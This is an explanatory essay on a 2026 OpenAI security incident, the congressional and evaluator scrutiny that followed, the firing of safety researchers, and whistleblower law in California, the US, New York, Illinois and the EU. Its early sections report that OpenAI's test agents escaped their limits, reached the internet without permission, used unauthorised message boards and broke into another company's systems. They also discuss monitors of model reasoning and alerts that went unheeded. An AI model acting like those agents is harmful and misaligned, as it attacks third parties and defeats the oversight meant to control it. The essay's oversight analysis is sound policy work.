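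MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026) reported that on 3 August Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, with a deadline of 24 August. The signatories asked OpenAI to release the logs, the computer records of the agents' actions. In the sixth question, they asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident.

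Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Johnson in their letter to schedule public hearings immediately. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to "answer questions under oath" about what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent.

All 19 people who signed the letter to Johnson were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the House. The majority party chooses the committee chairs, who schedule hearings, and it has the votes to issue subpoenas. Members of the minority cannot convene a hearing or compel a witness to attend (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Henry Waxman chaired his subcommittee in 1994, so the tobacco executives knew he could follow his invitation with a subpoena. Casar could only write to Johnson. Johnson had met OpenAI's Sam Altman in June, called the meeting very productive and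 spoken of regulating AI with a light touch.

OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August, a week late, and mostly referred him to reports that it and others had already published. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and listed nine matters that OpenAI had not addressed, including how many times its models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had told any government agency about the breach. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

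### The warnings that OpenAI left out

Casar's list did not include his question about earlier warnings. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that two employees had warned executives before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) takes this account from a later letter by Casar and other Democrats, who also complained that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the warnings.

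OpenAI didn't mention a warning, but it didn't deny that anyone had given one, and it failed to answer many of the other questions too. Still, Casar had asked directly about warnings, and the company could have answered without revealing anything useful to a hacker. Without the newspaper's sources, he would probably have had no reason to pursue the question.

The employees had complained about weak monitoring, but the accounts of their warnings do not suggest that they predicted this particular attack. It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have stopped it. In late October OpenAI said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This supports the employees, though it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack once the details of the attack are known.

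A monitor is also useless if nobody acts on its alerts. According to Casar's September letter, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the company let the tests continue both times. Hawley, who had opened an investigation into the breach, called this "reckless". In a letter quoted at length in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's leaders rebuilt a compromised server in early July and approved restarting the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing".

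OpenAI and investigators it had invited in reported the dates of the alerts, while the public learned of the staff warnings from the press. Congress relied on the published reports for much of its evidence about what the company had detected, and on the newspaper for evidence about what executives had said when employees objected.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI had asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the breach. Such evaluators read records or test models that the public cannot see, then publish their conclusions. They do not profit from selling the model, so their reports are more credible than a company's own. But METR had no legal power to demand documents, and could see only what OpenAI chose to show it.

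According to Casar, METR's investigation was strictly limited. The investigators had six days of supervised access and did not see everything the models had written. They could look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. They used AI to help analyse the records and acknowledged that they could not rule out errors in that analysis. METR published its report on 26 August and left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

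With so little time, the investigators needed someone at OpenAI who knew which records existed and what they meant. Tomek Korbak did this officially, as METR's technical point of contact. Jeffrey Wigand had similarly guided FDA staff through tobacco company documents, but he worked in secret, under a code name.

On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the sort of access employees have. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues.

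### The company's account of the dismissals

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", violating its policies and breaking the trust their work required. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company later told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly say which rules the researchers had broken.

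Constantin, summarising the Democrats' letter, writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. The company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety group that had also helped assess the breach.

An employer investigating a leak has good reason to worry about disappearing messages, though many people use them for ordinary privacy and turning them on does not prove that anyone sent a secret. They are a weaker sign of concealment than the ban on notes in Brown and Williamson's "deadwood" memo, but they create the same practical problem. No one can use the missing messages to prove OpenAI's charge or to clear the researchers.

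### The researchers' account

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever exceeded their job mandates. According to Constantin, they also say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak had evidently discussed the investigation with METR as part of his job, so the dispute is about which information he could share and how.

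Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him because of the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. The letter says the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made "every effort" to follow them as they stood. This claim leaves open the possibility that he broke a rule that was unclear or new.

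Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Advanced models often write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can check that text for signs of trouble. A company might build a more capable model whose reasoning nobody can read, and its competitors might then feel they had to do the same. Balesni said he had consulted board members and senior executives about this work, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

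Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox so that she could help with recruiting. She said she had asked IT to remove the access, but it failed to do so, and when she opened a sensitive message she reported it within minutes. If this is accurate, dismissal was a harsh punishment for an accident. Her case has no obvious connection with METR or with sharing information outside the company.

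The researchers also responded to a rumour that they had leaked information about Astra, OpenAI's newest model, to *The Information*, a technology news site. The site had published an article on 1 September about concerns that Astra was harder to monitor. The researchers said they did not know who the source was, and that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This gives them a plausible reason not to have leaked the information, but does not prove that they didn't. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

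### Were the three whistleblowers?

House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers do not describe themselves that way. Williams and Wigand admitted revealing information that a company wanted to keep secret, and argued that the public needed it. Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny revealing anything without permission. If that is true, OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. If OpenAI's account is true, they broke its rules, though perhaps for good reasons.

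Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord on external auditors two days earlier. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. All three writers help AI whistleblowers and support stronger outside oversight, so they are not neutral. The timing does not prove a motive, and if OpenAI wanted to escape outside scrutiny, that week was a bad time to fire people because the firings attracted so much of it.

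There is also some evidence that OpenAI tolerated dissent. In their own letter, the researchers mention that 394 employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and praise the company's tradition of open disagreement. This is compatible with both OpenAI's claim that it did not punish anyone for speaking out and the researchers' fear that the company had become less tolerant.

Outsiders can't decide who is right without seeing the messages, the policies in force when the researchers sent them, and the company's findings. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish these, since they could reveal the information it was trying to protect. It could still give the researchers specific written reasons for dismissing them without that risk, because they already know what they sent. For now the public has a general accusation from OpenAI and detailed denials from people with an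 interest in clearing their names. The denials are easier to test, but nobody independent has tested them.

Even a justified dismissal could frighten other employees if they do not know what they are allowed to do. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to let auditors work inside the company. Whether OpenAI should make its rules clearer does not depend on whether the three have any legal remedy.

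### The second letter and the missing chief executives

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman again. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models on hold until independent oversight existed. The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave him until 13 November to reply.

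OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by that date, though it may have replied privately. The House does not appear to have held the hearing with chief executives that Casar requested in August. The Democrats who had asked for it could not schedule one themselves until their party took control in January.

Hawley was in a better position, because he belonged to the Senate majority and chaired a subcommittee on disaster management. He sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

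Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, was one of the witnesses at Hawley's subcommittee hearing on 30 September. In his opening remarks, which he published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), he estimated about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He could explain why he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he had left more than two years before the breach and could not say from experience what its executives knew in the summer of 2026.

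The companies did face questions from a less powerful body, the New York City Council. On 5 October it heard from Coxon and other former insiders, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), the four companies could not say how large the worst-case risk was. Nobody knows that number, so they were not necessarily being evasive. Asking Altman whether he had heard his employees' warnings and what he did about them would have been a harder test for OpenAI, because he could have answered from memory.

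### When secrecy is reasonable

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than the tobacco companies had for hiding research on nicotine. A record of how an agent broke into another company could help someone else do the same. OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and Casar's August letter asked whether other users of that software were still exposed. If they were, publishing the complete logs, as the letter also demanded, could have put them in danger.

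That is a reason to delay publication or limit who sees the logs, but not to keep them from everyone. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. Congress and government agencies can also examine sensitive material in private. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they needed to judge its models' risks, which would largely avoid the problem.

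Answering many of Casar's other questions would pose little security risk. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning how often OpenAI's models had escaped their limits or whether the company had informed law enforcement. OpenAI had a better case for withholding the exact instructions and scoring rules it gave the agents, because it might want to use the test again.

Trade secrets are a harder case. The design of a new model may be worth billions to a competitor, and it may also determine whether anyone can monitor the model. The former employees who signed the 2024 open letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when they spoke about risks. But if the danger lies in the design, an employee may be unable to explain it without revealing a trade secret.

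Leaks can also make cooperation on safety harder. Balesni needed rival companies to discuss their plans candidly, which they were less likely to do if they expected to read about the talks in the press. The argument is reasonable, but the public would have to trust private negotiations among companies that profit from building the models. People could judge the result only if the companies published any limits they agreed on.

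Meta had a weaker case for secrecy. Publishing every rule might help users get around a chatbot's limits, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the document's confidentiality understandable. It also frustrated him, because he considered such documents some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave. Competitors or attackers might have learned something from the rest of the rulebook, but the passages on children contained no technical secret, and parents could have used them to decide whether to let a child talk to the chatbot.

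## Legal protection for insiders, then and now

When Brown and Williamson fired Jeffrey Wigand in 1993, few laws limited its power to do so. Most American employers could dismiss a worker for almost any reason, so a whistleblower was protected only if a specific exception applied. There are more exceptions now, including a California law written for AI companies, but they still do not cover many of the people who are first to learn about dangers.

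### The patchwork of the 1990s

Congress had protected private-sector whistleblowers one subject at a time. By 1993 federal law barred employers from punishing workers who reported unsafe workplaces, nuclear hazards or fraud against the government, but no statute protected those who reported dangerous products in general. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but only by federal employees. A government chemist therefore had more legal protection when warning about a toxic additive than a chemist at the company that used it.

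State law offered Wigand little more. Kentucky's whistleblower statute covered only public employees. Kentucky courts let other workers sue if their dismissal violated a policy in the state's constitution or statutes. But Wigand had complained about coumarin in pipe tobacco, which the company could apparently use legally. New York protected private employees who reported a danger to the public, but only if the danger resulted from a violation of the law.

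Merrell Williams was in an even weaker position, because these laws generally restrained only a worker's own employer, and he had exposed the secrets of his employer's client. Judges sometimes refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement that hid a crime, but an insider had to break the agreement before learning whether a judge would enforce it.

Congress later added broader protection in finance. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, trace the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. According to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley ended in dismissal, many because the definition of a protected employee left out people who worked for a private subsidiary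 of the listed company. Congress extended protection to subsidiary employees in 2010. Neither law helps an AI employee much unless the company has also deceived investors.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, supplements California's general whistleblower statute, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law. The new law also protects employees who report a danger that may be legal, but only if they are a "covered employee". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the definition, which is limited to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

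The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

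Employees outside the safety team can still report violations of the new legal duties that SB 53 created. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must follow their own published safety plans. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that employees can now correct a company's public claims about its safety plans, though only by telling the authorities. Tobacco scientists who knew that a public denial was false had no comparable law to rely on.

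A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI is unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The law does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

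Developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue and needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can block a dismissal before the trial, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. Employees who win can recover legal fees and, according to LawAI, damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a large developer, which the law defines as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

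### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of people.

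Insiders could take their concerns to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to act. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. An employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not ruled on the complaint within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs.

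Gitau and colleagues, who want Congress to pass the bill, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee might have to show that the company's response was inadequate as well as that the danger existed, and the company could point to any response, however superficial. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly, because AI companies pay their staff largely in shares or similar rights and courts have not settled whether back pay includes them. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose far more from the cancellation of his OpenAI units than from a few months without a salary. Another gap is that foreign employees may lose the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs.

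The bill has made little progress. Twenty-two groups endorsed it in a letter to the Senate committee responsible, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* recorded no committee action as of June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The amendment can take effect only if the final version includes it. A wider draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

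### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state relies on its general whistleblower law to protect insiders, the San Francisco Public Press reports. Since 2022, that law has covered contractors and former employees, and a report of a substantial and specific danger no longer has to involve a violation. Workers can report to a manager or a public body, though they must usually try to tell a manager first. They can win reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages. The whistleblower law does not expressly forbid contracts that waive these rights.

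Illinois's law, like New York's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must tell every employee about their rights, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, and the law amends the state's Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. It also provides for covered employees to report internally. The AI law gives individuals no new right to sue, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An employee would presumably sue under the Whistleblower Act, which already protects reports to managers and government agencies, bars company policies that prevent reports to the government, and allows claims for reinstatement and back pay.

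The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more people than any of the American laws. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders and suppliers' staff, as well as relatives whom an employer might punish in their place. LawAI notes that California's law leaves relatives out, although in many San Francisco area couples both partners work in AI. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. People can report to their employer or to a public authority, and may go public if official reports have failed or the danger is imminent. Contracts cannot waive these rights. The employer must prove that a punishment was unrelated to the report, and national law determines the compensation. The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, not of danger as such. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models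 to assess and reduce serious risks, so many dangers would also be breaches.

### Three insiders under the AI laws

Suppose a clerk at a California law firm is reviewing an AI developer's files and finds privileged memos showing that executives knew the company's agents could escape and attack hospital computers. He copies the memos, as Williams did, and gives them to a member of Congress and a newspaper.

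SB 53 would not protect the clerk, because he is not the developer's employee. California's general law applies to his own firm, but it has an exception that lets employers act against workers who violate lawyer-client confidentiality. The federal bill would cover him as an employee of the firm, but it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the firm would argue that copying privileged papers was not lawful. The developer does not pay him, so it is not his employer under the bill and could probably still sue him. Neither California law nor the federal bill protects the delivery to the newspaper. He might do better to tell a federal agency about the danger and let it demand the papers, although describing a lawyer's advice can breach the privilege too.

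A former executive has a much stronger case. Suppose she ran safety research at the same developer, objected to releasing the model, lost her job, and signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement to keep her health insurance. Like Wigand, she later advised a federal agency in secret and gave a television interview.

Both SB 53 and the federal bill would protect her original objection to her manager if she reasonably believed the danger met each law's test. It is unclear whether SB 53 would still cover her after her dismissal, because it defines a covered employee as "an employee" and does not mention former ones. The developer could argue that she was no longer covered when she signed the agreement. She could reply that courts must interpret the law liberally, and that a company could otherwise evade the ban on secrecy contracts by waiting until the day after it fired someone. Her argument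 seems stronger, but the text does not settle the question.

The federal bill explicitly covers former employees and bans retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". Under the bill, the developer could not cut off a former employee's insurance for talking to the agency, whatever she had signed. The developer could still sue her over the interview, and might also sue the broadcaster, as CBS had feared in 1995.

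The third insider is a safety researcher whom the developer dismisses for talking to an outside evaluator, as Tomek Korbak says OpenAI did to him. The researcher assesses dangerous models for a living, so he is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53, but an evaluator is not on the law's list of people he may tell. If he had also warned a manager or the attorney general, he could argue that this warning contributed to his dismissal, and the developer would have to meet the demanding standard of proof. If he told only the evaluator, SB 53 would probably not help him.

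The federal bill is slightly more promising. It protects reports to someone "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. An evaluator invited by the developer has some authority to investigate, but an independent nonprofit that takes no payment may not be working for the developer. The bill also protects people who assist investigations by Congress or government agencies, but this does not cover a private evaluation. Because the evaluator's own staff work for a different organisation, Gitau and colleagues think the bill would not protect them if they reported the developer. They propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access under a written agreement.

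Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Protecting conversations with evaluators would weaken that control only if the evaluators could publish what they learned.

### Does SB 53 cover too few people?

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and every employee. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote the bill, accepted the narrower definition of who was covered in early September 2025, days before it passed. When the San Francisco Public Press asked him why, he said he could not recall the details. An expert panel appointed by the governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. Contractors often test AI models for dangerous abilities, so leaving them out denies protection to some of the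 best-placed witnesses.

It is also hard to tell which employees qualify. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee deciding whether to speak has to guess which reading a judge will adopt.

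Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far. The new protection is mainly for employees who warn of a catastrophe before it happens. The Public Press reports this as an exception, and says the law otherwise protects employees only after harm has occurred. The law requires "reasonable cause to believe", not proof that a catastrophe will happen, though Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, suggested otherwise when she told the newspaper that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball". But it is still hard to judge in advance whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60, and an employee who guesses wrong could lose a career.

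SB 53's single-incident requirement is a more serious weakness. Cigarettes have killed enormous numbers of people one at a time, and a similar danger from AI, such as a chatbot that encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53 however many people died. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if her account is right, SB 53 would not have protected her unless she had reported a violation of law.

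The tobacco case also shows that a danger can matter even if it is legal. Brown and Williamson broke no law by putting Y-1 in ordinary cigarettes, but the FDA still needed to know about it. The AI employees who signed the 2024 open letter made the same point about their own industry. SB 53 recognises this, a move Wiener called "a very bold new step". According to the Public Press, federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protected warnings about legal hazards, and they also covered contractors.

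### Trade secrets and careless reports

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets. Thousands of employees might be able to describe a model's design to a competitor. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting protection to safety staff, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

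This is a good argument against protecting every leak to the press, but a weaker one against covering more workers, because reports under SB 53 go to managers and government officials, not to competitors. The law exempts the reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. Legislators could therefore protect contractors without letting them publish a model's design.

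Deciding when to protect public disclosure is harder. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels had failed or were clearly futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but they would exclude classified information. The open letter asked companies for something similar. However, an employee may honestly misjudge whether a channel has failed. If that employee publishes a description of how to attack a computer system, a court could later compensate the employee or the company, but could not make the information secret again.

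Broad protection could also shelter careless or self-interested reports. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file a vague warning to make the dismissal look like retaliation. The risk is greater if the law presumes retaliation whenever a punishment follows within 90 days of a report, as Gitau and colleagues propose. But the employer could rebut that presumption, and SB 53 lets developers discipline people for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects those people. A company with good records of an employee's poor work before the warning should be able to defend itself. Brown and Williamson might have defended itself this way against Wigand, since it had probably put him on notice before he wrote his coumarin memo.
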